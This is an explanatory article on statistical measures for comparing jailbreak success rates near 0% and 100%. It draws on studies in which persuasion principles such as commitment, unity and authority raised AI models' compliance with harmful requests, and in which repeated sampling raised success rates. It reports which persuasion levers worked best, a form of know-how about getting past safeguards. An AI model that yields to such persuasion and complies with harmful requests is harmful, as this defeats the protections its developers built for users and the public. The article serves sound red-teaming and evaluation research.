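# Choosing effect-size measures for comparing attacks on AI models when success rates are near 0% or 100%

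## Attack success rates and control rates

A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers measure how well a jailbreak works by sending a model the same harmful requests with and without the attack and recording the percentage it complies with in each case. To compare attacks or models, they reduce each pair of percentages to a single number, called an effect size. They can subtract one percentage from the other, divide one by the other, or convert both to odds before comparing them. Epidemiologists have used all of these measures for decades.

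When two attacks start from the same rate, all of these measures rank them in the same order. When the starting rates differ, the measures can disagree about which attack is stronger, and they disagree most near 0% and 100%. Current models produce rates in those regions. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models in 2026 and found success rates from 2% to 65% for single-message attacks and from 8% to 88% when the attacker could adapt over a conversation.

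### The experiment

Researchers send the model under test, called the target model, a list of harmful requests both without the attack (the control condition) and with it (the attack condition). A judge labels each response a success or a failure from the attacker's point of view, so "success" means that the safeguards failed. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses "attack" broadly, for anything that transforms the request or changes the target system's settings.

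The simplest control is the bare request. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used a more careful one. It tested seven principles of persuasion, each against a matched control prompt of similar length, tone and context that lacked only the principle. The study covered three models and six requests, with 500 conversations for each combination of model, request, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasion prompts. But the control rates for the seven principles ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and the underlying requests were the same throughout. A control rate therefore depends on how the requests are phrased, as well as on the model and the set of requests.

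The results of such an experiment fit in a two-by-two table. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small models with the same 50 harmful requests each time, and also sent the requests unmodified. For one of the attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, with one response per request and a Qwen3 model as judge, they counted:

| | Successes | Failures | Total |
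|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 22 | 28 | 50 |
| Control | 12 | 38 | 50 |

Medical researchers lay out their trials in the same way. Gallis and Turner (2019), in *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, give the example of a subsidy for malaria tests. Among people with a fever, 76 of 103 took the test with the subsidy, and 51 of 100 took it without. They call these shares, 73.8% and 51%, "risks", which in epidemiology just means probabilities, even when the outcome is good.

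The table doesn't show how the outcome of each request changed, even though the same 50 requests appear in both rows. The four counts would be the same whether the attack kept the original twelve successes and added ten, or lost all twelve and gained 22 new ones.

### Success rate, control rate and uplift

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes in the attack row, here 22 out of 50, or 44%. The control rate, which many papers call the baseline, is the same share in the control row, here 12 out of 50, or 24%. Uplift is the change from the control rate to the attack rate, and it means little without a stated scale. Here it is 20 percentage points.

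Uplift in points has several names. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (2026) uses "ASR gain" for the jailbreak rate minus the baseline rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the share of acceptable responses at baseline minus the share under attack. For the Vicuna counts, that would be 76% minus 56%, or 20 points again. Counting failures instead of successes does not change the size of a difference, but it does change ratios.

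Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Nguyen and colleagues count requests rather than responses, and when an attack gets several tries, a request is a success if any try passes the judge. *The Great Pretender* (2026) varies the strictness of the rule and points out that the same attack's success rate can fall sharply under a stricter rule, because prompts that passed by luck drop out. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the jailbreak ASR as one minus the refusal rate, so a rambling, useless answer counts as a success. Some judges use more than two grades. Meincke and colleagues used three because newer models often hedge, and a yes-or-no table made from such grades depends on whether the middle grade counts as a success.

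### Odds and log-odds

Odds are successes per failure, so a rate *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) gives the example of a coin, where the probability of heads is one in two and the odds are one to one. In the Vicuna table, the attack odds are 22/28, or 0.79, and the control odds are 12/38, or 0.32. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds.

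| Rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, a rate of 50% is zero, and rates equally far above and below 50% have the same value with opposite signs. The step from 50% to 90% is 2.20 and the step from 90% to 99% is 2.40, so gains of 40 and nine percentage points are about equal on this scale. Steps of the same size multiply the odds by the same factor. An attack that multiplies the odds by nine raises a success rate of 50% to 90%, but it raises a rate of 90% only to 98.8% and a rate of 1% only to 8.3%.

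The log-odds scale also has no upper or lower limit. Statisticians value this because a straight line fitted to probabilities can predict impossible values, below 0 or above 1. The medical study *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* gives this as its reason for using log-odds. However, a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, for example, the model Qwen3-8B complied with none of the 50 plain requests and with 25 of them under one attack. The uplift is 50 percentage points, but the uplift in log-odds can't be calculated until the analyst decides how to handle the zero.

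Stahel (2021) argues in *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* that log-odds are the right scale for effects on proportions. A gain of five percentage points may barely matter at 50%, in his view, but it is large at 5% and impossible above 95%. In log-odds, a move from 50% to 55% is about the same as a move from 10% to 12%, roughly 0.2 each. This scale is a plausible measure of how hard a change is to bring about, but it fits less well if the concern is the amount of harm. For a service that receives a million harmful requests a day, a five-point rise means 50,000 more compliant answers a day, whatever the starting rate.

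### Ceilings and floors

Suppose an attack raises the success rate from 45% to 55% on one model and from 89% to 99% on another. Both gains are 10 points, but the attack converted 10 of every 55 failures into successes on the first model and 10 of every 11 on the second. The log-odds increased by 0.40 on the first model and 2.50 on the second. A stronger attack could have gained at most another 45 points on the first model and one more on the second.

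The second model is near the ceiling, the region close to 100% where a rate has little room to move and can hide differences in strength. The floor is the equivalent region near 0%. Both terms come from psychological testing. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* notes that healthy adults may all score close to the maximum of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a screening test for dementia, so the test cannot separate them. Wang and Li (2025) explain in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* that anyone whose true score exceeds the maximum gets the maximum. An analyst who takes such scores at face value will underestimate the group's average at a ceiling and overestimate it at a floor.

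Wang and Li distinguish this from cases where the extreme value is the true value, such as a person who drinks no alcohol. A success rate can be either, depending on what it is used to measure. A rate of 100% is the true value, and the highest possible, for how often a model complied in a test. But if the rate is used to measure how powerful an attack is, two attacks that both reach 100% may differ greatly, because the test is too easy to distinguish them.

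Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are common enough to matter. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, and with the Qwen3 judge, four of the 24 success rates were 0% and one was 100%. Two of the three control rates were also 0%. Meincke and colleagues reduced the problem in advance by running a pilot without persuasion and choosing their six requests from those that the models neither always refused nor always complied with. This left room for the rate to rise or fall, but their control rate of 35.3% therefore applies to requests chosen because they drew mixed responses, not to harmful requests in general.

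### Estimates and the quantities they estimate

An attack that succeeds on 12 of 50 requests has a 24% success rate in that test. People usually want to use this rate to estimate something broader, such as how likely the model is to comply with a harmful request of that general kind. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Another 50 requests from the same pool could easily have produced 9 or 15 successes.

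George and colleagues show how far chance alone can move an estimate. If 25% of a population is obese, a random sample of 30 people has a 19.7% chance of including ten or more obese people, which would put the sample rate at a third or higher. Careful evaluators therefore report a margin of error with the rate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, draws standard errors on its charts of attack success rates. It also picks the best of 31 public attacks on one set of test scenarios and scores it on another. This is sensible because an attack may come first partly by luck, and scoring it on the same scenarios would then overstate its success rate.

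Sampling error is the better understood part of the problem, and it shrinks with more data. Chouldechova and colleagues are more worried about errors that persist. In their hypothetical example, a team's new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one succeeds 40% of the time. Saying that the new jailbreak is better makes a claim about the estimands, which the two rates support only under certain conditions.

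### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity, that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities behind the rates are comparable, and measurement validity means that the rates are valid measurements of those quantities.

They illustrate incoherence with an example from medicine. No one would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. They found much the same mistake in published jailbreak research. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, but the 89% came from selecting the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A careless control introduces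 the same mismatch by allowing fewer tries than the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 plain requests once each, the Qwen3 judge found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times and counted it as a success if any response succeeded, the rate was 50%. Subtracting a one-try control rate from a many-try attack rate therefore attributes to the attack successes that repetition alone can produce.

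Comparisons between kinds of harm are open to a similar objection. A model may comply more often with requests from one category than from another because the test's requests in the first category are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice-level exam in one subject and a graduate-level exam in the other.

Either the requests or the judge can make the measurement invalid. Chu and colleagues published a set of 160 "harmful" requests on which control rates ranged from 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in certain categories. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that compliance would clearly break the relevant company policy in one case. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly harmless. Requests like these raise the control rate for reasons unrelated to safety and push the rates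 being compared towards 100%.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack at 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases and at 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. The two judges were largely measuring different things. A judge that makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's can also produce a difference where none exists. Meincke and colleagues checked their AI judge against two human raters and found a correlation of about 0.73, which is decent agreement but leaves room for error.

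Changing the scale cannot fix a comparison that fails either condition. Huang and colleagues' 89% and 31% can be restated as odds of 8.1 and 0.45, or as log-odds of 2.09 and −0.80, but the comparison is still between the best of 392 responses and a single response. No formula can recover from these two rates how the rival attack would have done with 392 tries.

Comparisons that meet both conditions can still mislead for three reasons, and in these cases the choice of measure does matter. The first is the limits of the scale, as in the two 10-point gains above. The second is a small control sample. A model that complies with 2% of plain requests will show no successes in 36% of tests with 50 requests, and any measure that divides by the control rate is then undefined. The third is unequal baselines. For two of the seven principles that Meincke and colleagues tested, compliance rose from 54%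 to 63% and from 19% to 26%. The first gain is larger in points (nine against seven), but the second is about twice as large relative to its baseline (37% against 17%).

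## Calculating the measures from two success rates

Each measure needs only two inputs, the control rate *c* and the attack rate *a*, written as fractions between 0 and 1. In the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues, *c* is 0.353 and *a* is 0.513. The last column of the table shows the result of each formula for these two rates.

| Measure | Formula | No effect | Possible values | 35.3% to 51.3% |
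|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 100 × (*a* − *c*) | 0 | −100 to 100 | 16.0 |
| Relative risk | *a* / *c* | 1 | 0 upwards | 1.45 |
| Refusal ratio | (1 − *a*) / (1 − *c*) | 1 | 0 upwards | 0.75 |
| Share of refusals overturned | (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) | 0% | 100% or less | 24.7% |
| Odds ratio | [*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)] | 1 | 0 upwards | 1.93 |
| Log-odds shift | ln(odds ratio) | 0 | any number | 0.66 |
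| Cohen's *h* | 2 arcsin √*a* − 2 arcsin √*c* | 0 | −3.14 to 3.14 | 0.32 |
| Probit difference | Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*c*) | 0 | any number | 0.41 |

### Points, relative risk and refusals

The point difference is the easiest measure to interpret. The persuasion prompts produced 16 more compliant answers per 100 conversations than the control prompts did. The relative risk of 1.45 means that compliance was 45% more common with persuasion.

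Writers often confuse percentage-point gains with relative increases, even when describing their own work. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary version of the experiment on an older model, GPT-4o mini, with two requests and 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and prompt type. Averaged over the two requests, the authority principle raised compliance from 18.3% to 83.8%. On a web page summarising that study, Meincke and colleagues wrote that authority made the model "65% more likely to comply". The gain was about 65 percentage points, but in relative terms the model was 358% more likely to comply. A 65% increase would have raised compliance to only 30.2%.

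A relative risk also doesn't show the underlying rates. George and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% both have a relative risk of 2, although the first is an increase of 0.1 percentage points and the second is an increase of 45.

The refusal ratio is the relative risk of failure rather than success. In the 2026 experiment it was 0.75, so failures were three quarters as common under persuasion as in the control condition. "Refusal" here means any response that the judge did not count as a success, including evasive ones. One minus the refusal ratio is the net share of refusals overturned, about 25% in this experiment. It is a net share because any cases where the attack turned compliance into refusal are subtracted from those where it turned refusal into compliance.

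If the attack lowers the success rate, the refusal ratio rises above 1 and the share of refusals overturned becomes negative. Both measures can look dramatic when success rates are near 100%. In the 2025 study, the liking principle moved compliance with one request from 99.9% to 99.6%, a relative risk of 0.997. Refusals rose from one in 1,000 conversations to four, so the refusal ratio was 4 and the share overturned was −300%. Meincke and colleagues found no statistically significant change (p = 0.179).

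### Odds ratios and log-odds shifts

An odds ratio of 1.93 means that successes per failure nearly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.05. The relative risk was 1.45, so the model became only 1.45 times as likely to comply. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reported the same two rates and wrote that persuasion could "more than double the odds". That is slightly too high if "odds" has its technical meaning and much too high if it means probability. Medical researchers make this kind of mistake too. George and colleagues cite a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which misinterpreted odds ratios as relative risks.

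The odds ratio equals the relative risk divided by the refusal ratio. With the unrounded figures, 1.453 divided by 0.753 gives 1.93. A successful attack has a refusal ratio below 1, so its odds ratio is always further from 1 than its relative risk. The two measures are close only when the refusal ratio is close to 1.

George and colleagues therefore accept the odds ratio as an approximation of the relative risk only when the outcome is rare. For an attack, success has to be rare in both conditions, not just in the control. In one result from the 2026 study, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, a single model's compliance with a single request rose from 6% to 66%, which gives a relative risk of 11 and an odds ratio of 30. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, both are 2.00 to two decimal places.

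Swapping successes and failures inverts the odds ratio, from 1.93 to 0.52, and changes only the sign of the log-odds shift, from 0.66 to −0.66. An analyst who counts refusals and one who counts compliance therefore agree on the strength of the effect. They may disagree if they use relative risks, because compliance rose by a factor of 1.45 while refusals fell by a factor of only 1.33.

Multiplying the control odds by an odds ratio gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by themselves plus one converts them back to a success rate. If the control rate were 90%, the control odds would be 9. An odds ratio of 1.93 would raise them to 17.4, which is a success rate of 17.4/18.4, or 94.6%. On the log-odds scale, multiplication becomes addition, and each doubling of the odds adds 0.69.

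### Cohen's *h* and the probit difference

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed *h* for planning experiments. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, though less than log-odds do, and stays finite at both ends. The stretching makes equal values of *h* about equally easy to detect with a given sample size, wherever the rates lie. Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects, which would put the overall persuasion effect of 0.32 between small and medium. These labels are conventions for behavioural research and have no special meaning for jailbreaks.

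The probit difference assumes that a model's resistance varies between conversations along a normal bell curve, and that the model complies whenever resistance falls below some threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a success rate into the position of that threshold, in standard deviations from the average. The difference between the two positions is how far the attack shifted the curve, here 0.41 standard deviations. The log-odds shift can be interpreted the same way using a logistic curve, which has a slightly different bell shape, and is about 1.6 times as large for mid-range rates. Both measures are undefined if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

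### How the control rate limits each measure

Some measures limit an attack to a smaller effect when the control rate is high. The next table shows the most extreme value possible, which an attack with a 100% success rate would get.

| Measure | Control 2% | Control 20% | Control 50% | Control 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 98 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Relative risk | 50 | 5 | 2 | 1.11 |
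| Refusal ratio (lower is stronger) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Odds ratio | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Log-odds shift | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Cohen's *h* | 2.86 | 2.21 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Probit difference | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The relative risk cannot exceed one divided by the control rate, so no attack can double a success rate that is already above 50%. When the control rate is 90%, an attack that always succeeds has a relative risk of only 1.11. It would rank far below an attack that raises the rate from 2% to 3%, which has a relative risk of 1.5. The point difference has a less restrictive limit, which is 100% minus the control rate.

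A perfect attack overturns 100% of refusals, whatever the control rate. The difficulty with this measure arises when success rates are near 0%. Nearly every response is then a refusal, so the share overturned nearly equals the percentage-point difference. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 1% multiplies successes by ten but overturns only 0.9% of refusals.

The refusal ratio has an upper limit, which matters for attacks that backfire. If compliance under attack drops to zero, the ratio is one divided by the control failure rate. That is 1.02 at a control success rate of 2%, 1.25 at 20%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. This limit rises with the control success rate, while the upper limit of the relative risk falls.

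The odds ratio has no upper limit because the attack's odds of success grow without bound as its failure rate approaches zero. In practice, though, a large odds ratio is harder to reach when the control rate is high. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time has an odds ratio of 4,851 if the control rate is 2%, 99 if it is 50% and 11 if it is 90%. To reach 4,851 from a control rate of 90%, the attack could fail only about once in 44,000 tries.

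### Seven persuasion principles compared

The 2026 study is a useful test case because its control rates vary widely. Meincke and colleagues took seven principles from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. According to these principles, people defer to experts (authority), try to stay consistent with what they have agreed to (commitment), go along with those they like (liking), return favours (reciprocity), want what is about to run out (scarcity), follow what others do (social proof) and favour members of their own group (unity).

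Each rate in the table below is an average across the three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and the six requests, based on 9,000 conversations. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | Control | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Refusal ratio | Refusals overturned | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift | Cohen's *h* | Probit difference |
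|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 1.77 | 0.32 | 68% | 5.51 | 1.71 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 1.96 | 0.71 | 29% | 2.74 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 13% | 1.62 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 20% | 1.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
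| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 9% | 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.29 | 0.91 | 9% | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Commitment ranks first on every measure except relative risk, where unity is higher (1.96 versus 1.77) because its control rate is lower. Commitment added 36 points to a control rate of 47%, while unity added 22 points to a rate less than half as high. Commitment would have needed to reach 92% to match unity's relative risk. Scarcity and social proof could not have matched it, because their control rates of 54% and 57% cap their relative risks at 1.85 and 1.75.

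Scarcity's rank changes the most between measures. It is last on relative risk, fifth on percentage-point difference and fourth on the share of refusals overturned, where it is ahead of authority. Social proof is fifth on relative risk and second on the share of refusals overturned. Both principles had high control rates, which limit the relative risk and leave fewer refusals to overturn, so each overturned refusal is a larger share of the total.

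For a given percentage-point increase in compliance, a higher control rate lowers the relative risk and raises the share of refusals overturned. These two measures order eight of the 21 pairs of principles differently. When two attacks both raise compliance and one leads on both measures, it also has the larger point difference and odds ratio, because each of those increases with both measures. Commitment leads social proof on both, so it leads on the other two as well. Scarcity and liking each lead on one, and the other two measures also rank them differently, with scarcity having the larger point difference and liking the larger odds ratio.

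The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, which makes some of these rankings uncertain. With unrounded rates, unity's relative risk of 1.96 could be anywhere from 1.89 to 2.02, and commitment's could be at most 1.80, so unity ranks first regardless of rounding. Scarcity also ranks last on relative risk regardless of rounding. But the odds ratios of liking, scarcity and reciprocity (1.50, 1.45 and 1.42) are so close that rounding could have reversed their order.

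Verbal summaries of the study usually rank the effects by point difference without naming the scale. The study's summary describes commitment and unity as having the largest effects and liking and reciprocity the smallest. On relative risk, scarcity has the smallest effect and liking is in the middle of the seven. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) calls commitment "the strongest lever" in the study, which is right for point differences and odds ratios but not for relative risk.

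### When control rates are lower

In the table of seven principles, the odds ratio puts the top three in the same order as the point difference. This is partly because no control rate is below 19%. Jordan's own results include much lower ones. The study tested a persuasion technique on nine models, using 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion, with ten conversations per question in each condition. For two of Anthropic's models the results were:

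| Model | Control | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Refusals overturned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 36.5 | 2.2 | 52% | 4.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 25.8 | 5.0 | 28% | 6.9 |

Opus 5 was more susceptible than Opus 4.5 as measured by percentage-point difference and refusals overturned, but less susceptible as measured by relative risk and odds ratio. Jordan reports percentage-point differences, so Opus 5 appears as the model with the largest effect.

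The 2025 study by Meincke and colleagues has rates at both extremes. With one of its two requests, social proof raised compliance from 1.0% to 17.5%, and scarcity raised it from 47.9% to 77.0%. Scarcity added more percentage points (29.1 against 16.5) and overturned a larger share of refusals (56% against 17%), but social proof had the higher relative risk (17.5 against 1.6) and odds ratio (21 against 3.6). Near 0%, the odds ratio behaves much like the relative risk.

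Near the ceiling, the odds ratio behaves more like the refusal ratio. With the other request, social proof raised compliance from 90.4% to 95.8%, and reciprocity raised it from 12.2% to 22.5%. Reciprocity had the larger percentage-point gain (10.3 against 5.4) and the higher relative risk (1.84 against 1.06). But social proof reduced refusals by 56%, compared with 12% for reciprocity, and had the higher odds ratio (2.4 against 2.1).

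### Graded responses and odds

All these formulas treat each response as either a success or a failure. The AI judge in the 2025 study scored responses the same way, giving one point for compliance and none otherwise. The 2026 study graded responses as no, partial or full compliance, so it needed a rule to convert the three grades into a percentage. Whether the odds are strictly defined depends on that rule.

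In an invented example, 20 of 100 control responses comply fully, 30 comply partly and 50 refuse. Counting any compliance as success gives a rate of 50%, and counting only full compliance gives 20%. Both rates have proper odds, because each rule counts every response as either a success or a failure. Scoring partial compliance as half a success and taking the average gives 35%. The formula still produces odds of 35 to 65 from this average, but they are not successes per failure, because the responses do not divide into 35 that succeeded and 65 that failed.

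Now suppose that an attack leaves the 50 refusals alone but turns 20 of the partial answers into full ones. The three rules disagree completely about it:

| Rule | Control | Attack | Points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any compliance counts | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only full compliance counts | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.67 |
| Partial compliance counts as half | 35% | 45% | 10 | 1.52 (not a true odds ratio) |

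The online summary of the 2026 study defines the three grades and reports the percentages, but does not give the rule for converting one into the other. Dolan's (2026) news article about the study, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of control conversations, which suggests that partial and full compliance both counted. If so, the odds ratios for the seven principles are true odds ratios for at least partial compliance. If the percentages are average scores, the point differences still describe a change in the average grade, but the odds ratios and log-odds shifts are only transformations of the average scores, and the relative risks compare average scores instead of probabilities.

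Jordan shows one way to avoid this ambiguity. Two AI judges label each response as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification, and a response counts as a success only if both judges choose "complied". Jordan then recalculates every comparison under four other rules, so readers can see which definition of success the odds use and whether the result depends on it.

### The warning against ranking principles

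Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect varied substantially with how they had put the principle into a prompt. The table ranks seven particular pairs of prompts. A different prompt based on authority might have done better than the one for unity, on any measure. The control prompts also differed in wording, which led to a spread in control rates. Much of the disagreement between relative risk and the other measures comes from that spread.

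The 2025 study included a similar warning, and the results of the two studies support it. When effects are measured in points and averaged over the earlier study's two requests, commitment ranked first (90), followed by authority (66), scarcity (51) and unity (35). In the later study, which used new prompts, models and requests, commitment again ranked first, but unity was second, authority fourth and scarcity fifth. When Meincke and colleagues added more requests to the earlier study, commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the other six changed between analyses.

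## Choosing a measure for the question being asked

The measures can rank the same attacks differently, so an evaluator has to decide what the comparison is for. The percentage-point difference suits estimating how many additional harmful answers an attack would produce, and the relative risk suits reporting how many times more often it succeeds than a plain request. An evaluator may instead want to compare the strength of attacks that started from different control rates. Epidemiologists have argued since the 1950s about how to separate strength from the starting rate.

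### Additional harm and multiplied success

The point difference gives the number of additional harmful answers per 100 conversations. Medical researchers often invert this kind of difference and call the result the number needed to treat. The 16-point gain in the persuasion experiment inverts to about six (1 / 0.16), so the persuasion prompts produced one additional compliant answer for about every six conversations.

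The number needed to treat can differ greatly between groups with the same relative risk. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blood pressure treatment that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in two groups. To prevent one stroke, doctors had to treat 13 people in the group whose risk without treatment was 20%, and 167 in the group whose risk was 1.5%.

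Epidemiologists traditionally use relative measures to judge whether an exposure causes a disease and absolute measures to judge its impact. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces both habits to a 1959 paper and complains that epidemiologists pass them on uncritically. The division still makes some sense for attacks. If an attack raises a success rate from one in a million to ten in a million, the tenfold increase is good evidence that the attack affects the model, even though the additional harm is negligible for most services.

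### Predictions for other control rates

A measure of an attack's strength should keep the same value when the control rate changes. Epidemiologists call such a measure stable or portable. They care about this property because doctors usually know a patient's risk without treatment and have to predict the risk with treatment from an effect measured in other people.

The same exercise shows how much the choice of measure matters for attacks. Meincke and colleagues found an overall rise from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the attack rates predicted from this effect at other control rates, assuming in each row that one measure stays constant.

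| Measure held constant | Control 2% | Control 20% | Control 50% | Control 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference (16.0) | 18.0% | 36.0% | 66.0% | 106.0% |
| Relative risk (1.45) | 2.9% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 130.8% |
| Refusal ratio (0.75) | 26.2% | 39.8% | 62.4% | 92.5% |
| Odds ratio (1.93) | 3.8% | 32.6% | 65.9% | 94.6% |

The predictions are fairly close at control rates of 20% and 50%. At a control rate of 2%, they range from 2.9% to 26.2%, so an evaluator who extrapolates to a well-defended model could be wrong by a factor of nine. At 90%, two of the four predictions exceed 100%, which is impossible. A constant relative risk of 1.45 produces this error whenever the control rate is above about 69%.

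*On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) points out that a given relative risk or risk difference is incompatible with some baseline risks, while a given odds ratio is compatible with all of them. A refusal ratio below 1 also never predicts an impossible rate, because it only removes a share of the remaining refusals. A measure can't be constant across all control rates if it predicts an impossible rate at any of them, but it may still vary even if all its predictions are possible.

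### Sheps's argument for counting survivors

In a 1958 paper, the biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked whether researchers should count the living or the dead. Her answer, as Huitfeldt (2023) describes it in *Mindel C. Sheps*, depends on the direction of the effect. A polio vaccine can only help people who would otherwise have caught polio, so researchers should compare the numbers of cases. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so researchers should compare the numbers of survivors. In each case the denominator is the group the exposure could have affected.

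An attack can only create a success where the model would otherwise have refused. Sheps's reasoning therefore supports using the refusal ratio (which epidemiologists call the survival ratio) or, equivalently, the share of refusals that the attack overturns. The entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed the formula for that share in 1925 for testing insect sprays, because some of the insects would have died anyway.

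*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2022) explains when the survival ratio should be stable. Its example is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in patients who take penicillin. Some patients have what the paper calls a switch, a gene or combination of factors that makes penicillin trigger the reaction. Other patients may react to something else, whether or not they take penicillin.

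In a jailbreak test, a switch would be any feature of a conversation that makes the attack sufficient for success. A conversation then fails under attack only if the model would have refused anyway and the switch is absent. If these two things are independent, their probabilities multiply. With *c* for the control rate, *a* for the attack rate and *s* for the share of conversations with the switch:

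1 − *a* = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *c* gives a refusal ratio of 1 − *s*. Two models with the same share of switches therefore have the same refusal ratio, however often they comply without the attack.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette, an example from Huitfeldt's earlier work. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. The next table shows its effect in a healthy population and in a very sick one.

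| | Healthy | Very sick |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without the game | 10% | 90% |
| Risk of death with the game | 25% | 91.7% |
| Percentage-point difference | 15 | 1.7 |
| Relative risk | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Survival ratio | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The gun is equally dangerous to both populations, and only the survival ratio is the same for both.

### The assumptions behind the switch model

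The argument assumes that the exposure works in only one direction, which epidemiologists call monotonicity. Here, that means an attack never turns a success into a refusal. In the Vicuna test by Nguyen and colleagues, the attack overturned 26% of refusals if it kept all the original successes and 58% if it lost them all. The refusal ratio is the same in both cases. Huitfeldt and colleagues expect the ratio to remain roughly stable as long as few cases go in the opposite direction.

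Independence is probably the harder assumption to meet. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that people prone to allergies in general may be more likely to react both with and without penicillin. The same may well be true of harmful requests, because even a weak attack can get a model to answer a borderline request that it nearly answers anyway.

Suppose that half the requests in a test are borderline and half are severe. The control rate is 50% for borderline requests and 2% for severe ones, and the attack overturns 60% of refusals on borderline requests but only 5% on severe ones. The refusal ratio for the whole test is 0.76. If 80% of the requests were borderline, it would be 0.58, even though neither the attack nor the model had changed. To address this problem in patients, Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest separating them by markers of general susceptibility. Here, that would mean reporting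 a refusal ratio of 0.40 for borderline requests and 0.95 for severe ones, which are the same for either mix.

The model also assumes a particular kind of switch. In principle, a gene could instead prevent every allergic reaction unless the patient takes penicillin, and the relative risk would then be the stable measure. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider such genes implausible, partly because a gene that prevented all allergies would have spread to everyone long ago, while a gene that causes a reaction to penicillin did no harm to ancestors who never took it.

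That reasoning doesn't apply to software, where the second kind of switch is easy to imagine. Suppose a separate filter blocks 90% of harmful requests at random before they reach the model, and an attack gets every request past the filter. On requests the model would answer half the time, the success rate rises from 5% to 50%. On requests it would answer 5% of the time, the rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. The relative risk is 10 in both cases, but the refusal ratio is 0.53 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The right measure of an attack's strength therefore depends on how the attack works.

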